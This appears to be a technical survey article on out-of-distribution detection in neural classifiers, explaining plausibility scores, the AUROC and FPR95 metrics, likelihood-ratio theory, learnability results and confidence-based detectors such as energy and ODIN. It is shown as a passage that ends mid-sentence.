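# Ranking inputs by plausibility: out-of-distribution detection and abstention in learned classifiers

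## How a classifier can flag an unfamiliar input

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing that an input did not come from the same source as those examples, so that the system can decline to classify it or pass it to a person. This is needed wherever designers cannot control the inputs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the examples of a food classifier to which users upload selfies and a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver when it meets a scene unlike any in its training.

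A network trained to tell cats from dogs can only answer "cat" or "dog", even when it is given a photograph of an airplane. It may also give that answer with high confidence, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The network learned features that separate cats from dogs, and an airplane can happen to have some of them. Nothing in training rewarded features that separate both animals from aircraft. Adding pictures of everything else to the training set would be an endless task. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, dismissed that approach as intractable and looked for a signal in the already trained network.

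### From image to answer or abstention

The network receives the airplane photograph as a grid of numbers. Successive layers turn the grid into a feature vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that represents the picture within the network. A last layer turns the feature vector into logits, one raw number per class. Suppose the airplane's logits are 1.00 for cat and 1.75 for dog. The softmax function converts logits into class probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, which gives 0.32 for cat and 0.68 for dog.

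The two probabilities must add up to one, even when the picture resembles neither animal. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the exponential also magnifies small differences. If the dog logit had been 4.00 instead of 1.75, the classifier would have assigned the same airplane a 0.95 probability of being a dog.

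A detector adds two steps to the classifier. It first computes a plausibility score, a number that is higher when the input looks more like the training data. (In most papers it is just the "score", and in some it has the opposite sign.) The simplest score is the largest class probability, which is 0.68 for the airplane. The detector then compares the score with a cut-off. If the score is below the cut-off, the detector flags the input and the system abstains. Otherwise, the system gives the classifier's answer unchanged. With a cut-off of 0.80, the system abstains on the airplane. If the airplane had scored 0.95, the system would have answered "dog".

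Both steps work on an already trained classifier, which makes the detector "post-hoc". Yang and colleagues think this property matters for adoption in industry, where retraining a network can be too expensive.

Detectors differ mainly in which stage of the pipeline their score comes from. Some use a confidence score, such as the airplane's 0.68, which is computed from the logits or the class probabilities. These detectors flag an input as unfamiliar when its classification is uncertain.

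Distance scores measure how far an input's feature vector is from those of the training examples. If a classifier was trained on cats and dogs, an airplane image whose feature vector is far from both groups gets a low plausibility score, even if its logit for dog is much higher than its logit for cat.

Density scores come from a separate model that estimates how densely the training data are packed around an input. An input with little training data nearby gets a low score. The method needs no class labels.

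Yang and colleagues also list a smaller family of methods, in which a model tries to reconstruct the input and a poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unfamiliar. All of these methods measure proxies for where the input came from, and these can mislead. For example, a classifier can be uncertain about a genuine image of a dog. Li and colleagues argue from this mismatch that the usual detectors measure something other than membership of the training distribution, and that adjusting the formula cannot fix the problem.

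### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input is drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different one. These definitions depend on where an input comes from, not on how odd it looks.

Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift from the training distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y its label. Under semantic shift, P(Y) changes because inputs come from classes absent in training, such as an airplane shown to a classifier trained on cats and dogs. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but P(X) changes because they look different, as in a cartoon cat or a dog photographed through a dirty lens. The classifier has no correct label for the airplane, so the best it can do is abstain, but a good classifier should still label the cartoon cat correctly.

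For that reason, most OOD detection research targets semantic shift, and Yang and colleagues call detecting covariate shift controversial. They allow exceptions. For example, a hospital may want a diagnostic model to answer only on scans that match its training data exactly, and to abstain if their appearance changes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, includes a "full-spectrum" test in which a detector must accept familiar classes whose appearance has changed and still flag new classes. All the approaches it covered did markedly worse on this test than on the standard one, in which the familiar classes keep their usual appearance.

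OOD inputs also vary in how hard they are to detect. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, as a fox resembles a dog, while far OOD inputs, such as television static, plainly differ from it. In practice, researchers define the two categories by choosing datasets for each. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, uses "near" for datasets with semantic shift alone and "far" for those that also look obviously different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the near datasets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain photographs of other things. The far datasets, as *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists them, include handwritten digits, house numbers and close-ups of textures. The labels depend on the training set, so CIFAR-10 becomes a near OOD dataset for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100.

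OOD detection differs from outlier detection, though the two are easy to confuse. A hairless cat photographed from below is an outlier among pictures of cats and dogs, since few others look like it. But the picture still comes from the distribution that supplied the training data, so it is ID, and the classifier should try to classify it. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, stress that a second distribution can also produce inputs that are not outliers under the first. For example, a picture of a fox sitting on a lawn may look ordinary if the training photographs show dogs in the same setting.

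Someone cleaning a dataset for outliers can examine all the observations at once and pick out those that differ from the majority, whereas an OOD detector has to test each new input as it arrives against a training set fixed in advance.

### Counting the errors

The table below lists ten invented images with the scores that a cat-and-dog classifier might give them, from highest to lowest. The last column shows each score squared, for later use.

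| Image | Source | Score | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | ID | 0.99 | 0.9801 |
| Labrador | ID | 0.96 | 0.9216 |
| Fox | OOD | 0.94 | 0.8836 |
| Siamese cat | ID | 0.91 | 0.8281 |
| Poodle | ID | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| Rabbit | OOD | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Airplane | OOD | 0.68 | 0.4624 |
| Hairless cat | ID | 0.62 | 0.3844 |
| Teapot | OOD | 0.56 | 0.3136 |
| Television static | OOD | 0.52 | 0.2704 |

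With the cut-off at 0.80, the detector flags the rabbit and every image that scores below it. These include the hairless cat, one of the five ID images, so the false alarm rate (the share of ID inputs flagged) is 20%. The detector accepts the fox, one of the five OOD images, so the miss rate (the share of OOD inputs accepted) is also 20%. If the cut-off is lowered to 0.60, the detector accepts the hairless cat and the false alarm rate falls to zero, but it also accepts the rabbit and the airplane, which raises the miss rate to 60%.

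Hendrycks and Gimpel note that a detector's accuracy is misleading when one kind of input far outnumbers the other. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a cut-off. The curve shows how the two error rates trade off as the cut-off changes. The area equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counted as half. A perfect ordering gives 1, and random scores give 0.5.

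With five images of each kind, there are 25 pairs. The tabby and the Labrador each score above all five OOD images, which makes ten correct pairs. The Siamese cat and the poodle each score above every OOD image except the fox, which adds eight more. The hairless cat scores above only the teapot and the static, which adds two. The total is 20 correct pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 0.80.

The other common measure, FPR95, is the miss rate at a single cut-off, the one at which the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. "FPR" stands for false positive rate. Liang and colleagues, like much of the field, count ID inputs as the positives, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector wrongly accepted, not a false alarm. With five ID images, the detector cannot accept exactly 95%. Accepting four gives only 80%, so the cut-off has to drop to 0.62 to accept all five. The detector then also accepts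 the fox, the rabbit and the airplane, and FPR95 is 60%.

That figure depends heavily on one strange cat. Take the hairless cat out of the table and the cut-off can rise to 0.85, which only the fox clears. FPR95 falls from 60% to 20%, while the AUROC moves from 0.80 to 0.90. An outlier among the ID inputs is costly for either measure, but FPR95 is set by the lowest-scoring ID inputs, and so a few of them can dominate it. (A real test set has thousands of images, and no single one matters this much.)

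Squaring the scores changes all ten numbers and the gaps between them but leaves the images in the same order. Each of the 25 pairs therefore comes out as before, and the AUROC is still 0.80. FPR95 is also still 60%, once the cut-off moves to the hairless cat's new score of 0.3844. Any function that always increases over the range of the scores would preserve both metrics. However, a given cut-off has a different meaning on the new scale. The old cut-off of 0.80 corresponds to 0.64, and an engineer who forgot to convert it would flag the poodle along with the hairless cat, doubling the false alarm rate to 40%.

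Both measures therefore assess only how the scores order the inputs, not whether 0.94 is a sensible score for a fox. That order can be described as a plausibility ranking, though this is not a standard term in the literature.

### History

An early landmark in detecting unfamiliar inputs to neural networks is Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Industrial users had trouble demonstrating that a trained network would remain reliable in routine use, and Bishop identified novel inputs as one potential source of error. He proposed a quantitative measure of novelty and tested it on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. According to Zhang and Wischik, Bishop treated detection as a choice between two distributions, familiar and unfamiliar, based on the ratio of their densities at the input (the likelihood ratio). The density of unfamiliar inputs is unknown,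 so he assumed it was constant, which reduces the ratio to a score based only on the density of familiar inputs.

The current literature begins with Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed the largest class probability as a baseline score and tested it on images, text and speech. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of scenes as the OOD inputs, the score reached an AUROC of 0.95. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but genuine digits mostly scored higher still, and the AUROC was 0.90. The confidence was therefore useful for ranking inputs, even though it was worthless as the probability of being right about any one of them.

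The ranking was less useful for inputs close to the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program on *Wall Street Journal* text to label words by part of speech. The AUROC was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for blog posts, which are closer in style to newspaper prose.

Liang and colleagues soon modified the baseline to create ODIN, which cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% in one comparison on CIFAR-10. The size of the gain was partly due to the test conditions, since they tuned ODIN's settings on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset, and a deployed system will rarely have such images. However, they reported that the choice of tuning images seemed to make little difference.

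By 2022 the first OpenOOD benchmark supported 35 methods, some borrowed from neighbouring fields such as anomaly detection. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, counted six earlier surveys published since 2021, and gave a separate category to detectors built on large pre-trained models, which are trained on vast datasets before being applied to a particular task. New detectors continue to appear, and *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) cites several from that year. It is less clear how much the newer methods have improved detection. Li and colleagues, who criticise the whole approach, judge that simple scores such as the 2016 baseline remain highly competitive, even on the more sophisticated benchmarks.

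## What an ordering of inputs can and cannot establish

Every detector puts inputs in some order. For any pair of ID and OOD distributions there is a best order, and statisticians have known its form since 1933. But this order depends on the OOD distribution, which the detector's designer usually does not know.

### The best order

The AUROC uses scores only to compare one input with another, which is why squaring the scores in the earlier table left it unchanged. Reversing the order reverses every comparison, so an AUROC of 0.92 becomes 0.08.

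The best order follows from a lemma of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, which Zhang and Wischik apply to OOD detection. Suppose a designer will accept a false alarm rate of 5%. Flagging a small region of the input space raises the false alarm rate by the share of ID inputs in it, and the detection rate by the share of OOD inputs in it. To catch the most OOD inputs, the designer should flag the inputs with the lowest likelihood ratio of ID to OOD first, until the false alarm rate reaches 5%. A detector that departs from this rule must flag some region with a higher ratio while accepting one with a lower ratio. Swapping two such regions with equal shares of ID inputs would catch more OOD inputs at the same false alarm rate.

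The argument works for any false alarm rate. Ordering inputs by the likelihood ratio therefore gives the highest possible AUROC and the lowest FPR95, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*.

A small example shows how much depends on the OOD distribution. Let x be the average brightness of a photograph, rescaled so that the training photographs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). Suppose the OOD inputs are overexposed photographs that follow N(2, 1). The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

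−x²/2 + (x − 2)²/2 = 2 − 2x,

so the best order runs from the darkest photograph to the brightest. If the OOD inputs are underexposed instead and follow N(−2, 1), the log ratio is 2 + 2x, and the best order is the exact reverse.

The AUROC of the darkest-first order is the probability that a random overexposed photograph is brighter than a random training photograph. The difference in brightness has mean 2 and variance 2, so the AUROC is 0.92. The same order has an AUROC of 0.08 for underexposed photographs.

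A designer who does not know which way the exposure will go wrong could rank photographs by their ID density, which falls with distance from 0 in both directions. This order scores 0.86 on either alternative. It is the best order if over- and underexposed photographs are equally common, since the likelihood ratio against that mixture is e²/cosh(2x), which also falls with distance from 0. But it does badly on a kind of alternative that Zhang and Wischik describe, an OOD distribution with the same mean as the ID distribution and a much smaller spread. If the OOD photographs follow N(0, 0.1²), nearly all of them lie closer to 0 than a typical training photograph does, and the density order scores 0.06.

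| Order, most plausible first | AUROC against N(2, 1) | AUROC against N(−2, 1) | AUROC against N(0, 0.1²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest to brightest | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Brightest to darkest | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Nearest to 0 first (ID density) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Farthest from 0 first | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.94 |

No row does well in all three columns. More training photographs would not help the designer choose a row, because the example already assumes the ID distribution is known exactly.

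A more accurate model of the ID data does not always give a better order. Li and colleagues consider the overexposed case and rank inputs by their density under a model N(μ, 1). The AUROC is 0.86 at μ = 0, where the model matches the training distribution exactly, and rises to 0.919 at μ = −1, where it does not. As μ goes to minus infinity, the model's fit to the training data becomes infinitely bad, but the AUROC approaches its maximum of 0.921.

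### Stand-in distributions

Zhang and Wischik argue that many detectors are already likelihood ratios, with a proxy in place of the unknown OOD distribution. Bishop's constant density is the simplest proxy, and it orders inputs by ID density alone. If OOD photographs in the brightness example were spread evenly between −10 and 10, this order would be the best one and would score 0.92.

On their reading, each of the later scores in the table ranks inputs as if the OOD inputs came from the distribution in the right-hand column.

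| Score | Stand-in OOD distribution |
|---|---|
| ID density | The same density everywhere |
| ID density divided by density under a model of images in general | Images in general |
| ID density divided by density under a model of altered training images | Training images with the background kept and the objects destroyed |
| ID density corrected for the complexity of the image | Images whose probability halves with each extra bit of compressed file size |
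| ID density divided by density under a model of small patches | Images with realistic local detail and no larger structure |
| Low entropy of the class probabilities | Training-like inputs, with ambiguous ones over-represented |

The last row covers confidence scores. Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes, and with two classes it gives the same plausibility ranking as the largest class probability. If H(x) is the entropy at input x, the stand-in density is proportional to e^H(x) times the ID density. Zhang and Wischik knew of no work on what such a distribution looks like, but some of this can be worked out from the formula. With two classes, e^H(x) lies between 1 and 2, so the stand-in density is never more than twice the ID density. Ranking inputs by a cat-and-dog classifier's confidence is therefore the best order for detecting inputs from a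 distribution of cats and dogs in which the hard-to-classify ones appear more often than usual. That distribution includes airplanes only if the training distribution already did.

A score that fits this framework isn't necessarily a good one, because almost any positive score can serve as a likelihood ratio. Dividing the ID density by the score and rescaling the result into a distribution gives the stand-in. The framework does help identify the assumptions behind a score. Zhang and Wischik leave open how to choose a stand-in that works against many different OOD distributions. They note that collections of real images have worked better than altered training images, and suspect this is because real images are closer to the OOD inputs used in tests.

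### When ID data are enough

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied whether an algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from labelled in-distribution (ID) examples alone. The algorithm chooses a detector from a fixed class and may face any pair of ID and OOD distributions in a given collection. Detection is "learnable" if, as the training set grows, some algorithm's expected loss approaches the lowest that the class allows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection. The loss counts both wrong labels and errors in flagging inputs as OOD, and OOD inputs may make up any share of the test data.

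The main obstacle is overlap: some inputs could have come from either distribution. A detector can avoid all misses by flagging everything, or all false alarms by accepting everything, but it can't avoid both when the distributions overlap. The best compromise depends on how common out-of-distribution inputs are, which can't be learned from the in-distribution examples.

Removing the overlap does not, in general, make detection learnable. One of the impossibility theorems applies to non-overlapping pairs when the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can divide into flagged and accepted in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible.

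| Collection of ID–OOD pairs | Further conditions | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | The class contains at least two detectors that flag different inputs | No |
| Any collection with an overlapping pair | For that pair, the class allows ID loss arbitrarily close to zero, and likewise OOD loss, though not necessarily with the same detector | No |
| All non-overlapping pairs | Finite VC dimension; for every input, some detector flags it; there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept | No |
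| All non-overlapping pairs | Fully connected networks, or standard confidence scores computed from them; flagging an ID input costs at least as much as mislabelling it | Yes for some network size if the number of possible inputs is finite; otherwise no |
| Pairs with finitely many ID distributions between them | Bounded input space | Yes, if and only if for each ID distribution a single detector is nearly the best on both kinds of loss, whatever the OOD distribution |
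| Pairs whose equal mixture has a density bounded above and away from zero | Input space of finite size; a loss-free detector for every pair; finite Natarajan dimension (a multi-class counterpart of VC dimension) | Yes |

The fourth row covers digital images, because they are finite in number, but it does not show that detection is practical. The number of possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, has about 7,400 digits. In the one-class version of the theorem, the class of detectors must contain nearly every possible way of dividing the inputs. An algorithm with that much freedom could accept the images it saw in training and flag all others. It would succeed once the training set covered almost every image that could occur, which no real training set does.

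In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues extended the theory to AUROC, which does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. Overlap remains an obstacle. They prove that learning is possible only if the best AUROC against a mixture of two OOD distributions equals the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each. The brightness example fails this condition because the best AUROC is 0.92 against either overexposed or underexposed photographs alone, but only 0.86 against an equal mixture of the two. Any ordering therefore has an average AUROC of at most 0.86 across the two alternatives, so it must fall at least 0.06 short of the best on at least one of them.

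Fang and colleagues also have positive results for AUROC. For non-overlapping pairs and a finite number of possible inputs, they show that ranking is learnable if and only if, for every pair, the class contains an order that puts all ID inputs above all OOD inputs. This assumes that the class is rich enough to place any single input at the bottom. They found no AUROC counterpart to the fifth row of the table.

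In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relaxed the standard of success to a "non-uniform" one, which lets the number of training examples needed vary without a common limit from one pair of distributions to another. They proved that even under this standard, and with no restriction on the class of detectors, a lack of overlap between the two distributions is not sufficient for learnability. This disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues.

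Their positive results assume some regularity. Detection is learnable in the non-uniform sense if ID and OOD inputs are more than some fixed distance τ apart, or if they do not overlap and either the ID or the OOD density is smooth enough. In both cases, there is a common limit on the number of examples needed if the ID inputs all fit within a region of fixed diameter. Requiring the ID inputs to fill a convex region, one without dents or holes, helps only if they also have a density, and even then there is no common limit.

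Garov and Chaudhuri's basic procedure accepts an input only if it could not be OOD under any pair consistent with the training examples. With a gap of τ, it accepts every input within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It needs no OOD data because it relies on the assumed gap, where other methods rely on a stand-in distribution. Fang and colleagues likewise note that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds in the limit if there is such a gap, the input space is closed and bounded, and the ID classes are learnable.

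These conditions are much easier to meet for far OOD inputs than for near ones. If a classifier of handwritten digits receives colour photographs, there is plausibly a gap between the two kinds of image that a detector can exploit. Fang and colleagues warn that near OOD tasks may involve overlap, and they leave a theory of when such tasks are feasible as an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks happen to have convenient properties. This is plausible, and it would mean that good benchmark results carry over to a new setting only if that setting shares those properties.

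### What the order leaves out

Even the best ordering omits the size of the gaps between scores. In the earlier table, the Labrador ranks one place below the tabby, with a score difference of 0.03, and the rabbit ranks one place below the poodle, with a difference of 0.10.

The order also does not determine the probability that an input is OOD. If r is the likelihood ratio and α is the share of OOD inputs among all inputs, Bayes' rule gives

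P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + r(1 − α)/α).

When the OOD inputs are overexposed, a photograph with brightness 1.5 has a likelihood ratio r of e^(−1), or about 0.37. The probability that it is OOD is 73% if half of all inputs are OOD, but 2.7% if one in a hundred is. Its place in the order is the same in both cases, because the probability falls as r rises whatever the share of OOD inputs.

For the same reason, an order does not determine a cut-off. We can use held-out ID inputs to choose a cut-off that gives a particular false alarm rate, but the miss rate still depends on what the OOD inputs are. With the darkest-first order and a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector misses 36% of overexposed photographs and nearly all underexposed ones.

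The orderings from two detectors also do not determine how the sum of their scores ranks inputs. Suppose one detector gives inputs A and B scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.5. The sums are 1.2 and 1.1, so A ranks higher. Taking the square root of the first detector's scores leaves its order and AUROC unchanged, but the sums become 1.25 and 1.27, so B ranks higher. Li and colleagues normalised two scores before adding them, and the sum did not consistently beat either score alone. Normalising puts the scores on a common scale, but it adds an assumption about how gaps in one score compare with gaps in the other. Adding is justified when the scores are log likelihood ratios of two features that are independent within both the ID and the OOD distribution, so it depends on the scores' magnitudes as well as their order.

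Ranking theory, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn devised in the early 1980s, makes the same need explicit in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief. The theory gives each possibility a number for how firmly a person disbelieves it, with 0 meaning no disbelief. A proposition's rank is the lowest rank among the possibilities that would make it true. The person updates on evidence by subtracting ranks.

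Suppose someone looking at a blurred picture gives "dog" rank 0, "fox" rank 2 and "airplane" rank 5, then learns that it is not a dog and believes this with firmness 2. "Not a dog" had rank 2, so they subtract 2 from the fox and the airplane and raise the dog to 2. The new ranks are 0 for the fox, 2 for the dog and 3 for the airplane. If the fox had started at 4, the initial order would have been the same, but they would have subtracted 4, and the new ranks would be 0 for the fox, 1 for the airplane and 2 for the dog. The same order and evidence lead to different conclusions because Spohn's rule uses the gaps between ranks, and a detector's plausibility ranking has no such gaps.

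### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that distance and confidence scores measure something other than where an input came from. If they are right, the usual detectors rank inputs by the wrong quantity. The conference version of their argument, *Position* (2025), is about supervised classifiers. The extended version adds that density models have the same problem, because the in-distribution density at an input is not the probability that the input is out-of-distribution.

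Li and colleagues argue that training a classifier on cats and dogs does not reward features that set airplanes apart. Without such features, an airplane and a dog can have nearly the same feature vector. Two inputs with the same feature vector get the same distance score and the same logits, so no formula applied afterwards can separate them. As evidence that this happens, they report that even a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images cannot fully separate the harder OOD sets.

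Some researchers regard uncertainty about a network's parameters as the proper signal for out-of-distribution detection. With unlimited in-distribution data, this uncertainty would vanish, but out-of-distribution inputs would still exist.

One reply draws on the learnability results, which show that in-distribution data can be enough when there is a gap between it and out-of-distribution data. But the gap has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Images of airplanes may be far from images of dogs in pixel space but overlap with them in feature space, in which case the classifier has removed the gap the theorem requires. The reply therefore works better for detectors built on other representations than for those built on a narrowly trained classifier. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection, but they find that substantial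 errors remain.

A second reply is that Li and colleagues ask for something no detector trained on ID data alone can deliver, whether or not it is built on a classifier. They want methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, this requires an OOD distribution and the share of inputs that are OOD, and the brightness example shows that ID data cannot supply either. The remaining objection specific to classifiers is that they may discard information a detector would need under any reasonable stand-in for the OOD distribution. Li and colleagues do consider adding an "anything else" class to the classifier, which amounts to choosing a stand-in, and conclude that this works only when the examples in that class resemble the OOD inputs that later arrive.

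A low AUROC can result from a flawed benchmark rather than a poor detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) identifies a benchmark that had placed a class from the training set among the OOD inputs. Correcting the protocol raised the AUROC from 0.326, well below chance, to 0.911. The paper presents this as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, and a flaw in one benchmark does little to weaken their claim about what classifiers learn.

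*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) also supports the diagnosis. It compares 21 detection methods on 56 differently trained versions of the same network. Scores closely tied to the classifier's confidence did much worse when the classifier had misclassified the ID inputs, so methods that use these scores risk confusing hard ID inputs with OOD ones.

Perhaps the best defence of confidence scores is that users often care more about whether an answer is wrong than about where the input came from. Paplhám and colleagues agree with Li and colleagues that the likelihood ratio is unrelated to the classifier's loss, but add that the best score changes once detection becomes part of the classifier's task, for example when a system abstains both to avoid mistakes and to reject OOD inputs.

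They also tested how far the two goals diverge by ranking 14 methods of estimating uncertainty, first by OOD detection and then by how well they identified avoidable error (the classifier's loss beyond that of the best possible predictor). On a version of CIFAR-10 with about fifty human labels per image, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 for near OOD inputs and 0.04 for far ones. On a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. A score that is poor at OOD detection can therefore still be useful for deciding which familiar inputs to answer. But a high confidence score is still a failure for the airplane that a classifier labels "dog", because the answer is wrong and the score does not indicate this.

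## Scores from the classifier's confidence

Confidence scores take the least extra computation of any plausibility score, because the classifier already computes the logits. They assume that training favors decisive outputs on familiar inputs, so an indecisive output suggests an unfamiliar input. Decisiveness can be measured in several ways, which can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders.

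### From logits to a single number

Suppose a classifier has K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the largest of which is z_max. The softmax probability of class k is

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

The maximum softmax probability, the baseline from 2016, is the largest of the classifier's K class probabilities. Entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, uses all of them. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches log K when the classes share it equally, so its negative serves as a plausibility score. With three or more classes, the two scores can disagree. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have a higher maximum than (0.5, 0.5, 0), but they also have higher entropy, 0.95 compared with 0.69. Negative entropy therefore ranks an input with the second set of probabilities as more plausible.

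Two other scores skip the conversion to probabilities. The maximum logit is simply z_max. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, is the log-sum-exp of the logits:

log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

The energy score is a smoothed maximum that lies between z_max and z_max + log K. Its name comes from energy-based models, which assign low energy to inputs that resemble the data. The score is the negative of the energy.

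In this invented example, a classifier has the classes husky, malamute and teapot. It gives the logits (10, 9, 0) for a photograph of a sled dog and (4, 0, 0) for one of an airplane. The last row of the table uses the temperature method described below.

| Score | Sled dog (10, 9, 0) | Airplane (4, 0, 0) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.73 | 0.96 | Airplane |
| Negative entropy | −0.58 | −0.18 | Airplane |
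| Maximum logit | 10 | 4 | Sled dog |
| Energy score | 10.3 | 4.0 | Sled dog |
| Maximum softmax probability at temperature 1,000 | 0.33455 | 0.33422 | Sled dog |

A network may have strong evidence that one image shows one of two similar dog breeds, and only weak evidence that another image shows a husky. Softmax assigns low confidence to the first image because the two breeds have similar scores. It assigns near-certainty to the second, despite the weak evidence, because every other class scores much lower than husky.

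### What softmax discards

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logits (4, 0, 0) and (10, 6, 6) both give a maximum probability of 0.96, but their energy scores are 4.0 and 10.0.

Taking the logarithm of the maximum probability shows how the scores are related:

log p_max = z_max − log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

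The log of the classifier's confidence (its maximum softmax probability) equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Liu and colleagues argue that both terms tend to be higher for in-distribution inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

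Across six OOD datasets, replacing the maximum probability with the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two datasets, textures and house numbers, even though FPR95 improved on both. The lowest-scoring ID inputs determine FPR95, so one plausible explanation is that the energy score mainly improves the ranking of ID images like the sled dog, which the classifier recognises strongly but cannot assign to a single class.

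Liu and colleagues also describe the energy score as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs. They reason that each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and that the energy score of training inputs rises because the correct class dominates the sum. For a small step taken directly on the logits, the score does rise whenever the correct class already has the highest probability. But the argument covers only training inputs, and a useful score must also stay low for inputs unlike them.

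The training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities. Adding the same function of the input to every logit would leave the loss unchanged but shift the energy score by exactly that function. The loss therefore cannot force the energy score to follow the density. When the score does separate ID from OOD inputs, the separation must come from the network's architecture and the way the optimiser works.

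### Temperature and ODIN

ODIN, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2017, divides every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax. Training uses T = 1. Engineers often adjust T after training to calibrate a classifier, so that its confidence matches its accuracy on ID inputs. Liang and colleagues instead chose T to separate ID from OOD scores, and used T = 1,000 in one of their main comparisons. At that temperature, a classifier with three classes assigns each a probability close to one third. These values are useless as probabilities but can still rank inputs.

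For large T, the maximum probability is approximately

(1/K) × (1 + (z_max − z_mean)/T),

where z_mean is the average logit. ODIN at a high temperature therefore ranks inputs by how far the top logit stands above the average. That distance is 3.67 for the sled dog and 2.67 for the airplane, so the order is the reverse of the one at T = 1. The switch happens at a temperature of about 6.2. At low temperatures a close runner-up does most to reduce the score, while at high temperatures every class counts equally.

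*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) credits ODIN's success to its move from probabilities back toward logits, and traces the maximum-logit score to the same insight. However, ODIN's temperature-scaled softmax still cancels any constant added to all the logits, so (4, 0, 0) and (10, 6, 6) get the same score at every temperature.

ODIN's second component changes the image. The detector computes how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

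x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_max).

The final score is the network's maximum probability for the altered image x′. Liang and colleagues found that the alteration tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. The alteration requires an extra forward pass and an extra backward pass through the network.

ODIN's tuning on held-out OOD images covered ten temperatures and 21 values of ε. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changes the search for ε so that it needs no OOD images. ODIN's gain also depended on the network. The FPR95 of 4.3% was for a DenseNet. On the same images, ODIN lowered a Wide ResNet's FPR95 only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

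### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large class of networks, moving an input far enough from the training data in almost every direction brings the classifier's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function of its input plus a constant. The on–off patterns divide the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and the network has this form on each. Multiplying an input x by an ever larger number α traces a straight line outwards from the origin. The line cannot return to a convex region after leaving it, and there are finitely many regions, so it must eventually stay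 in one.

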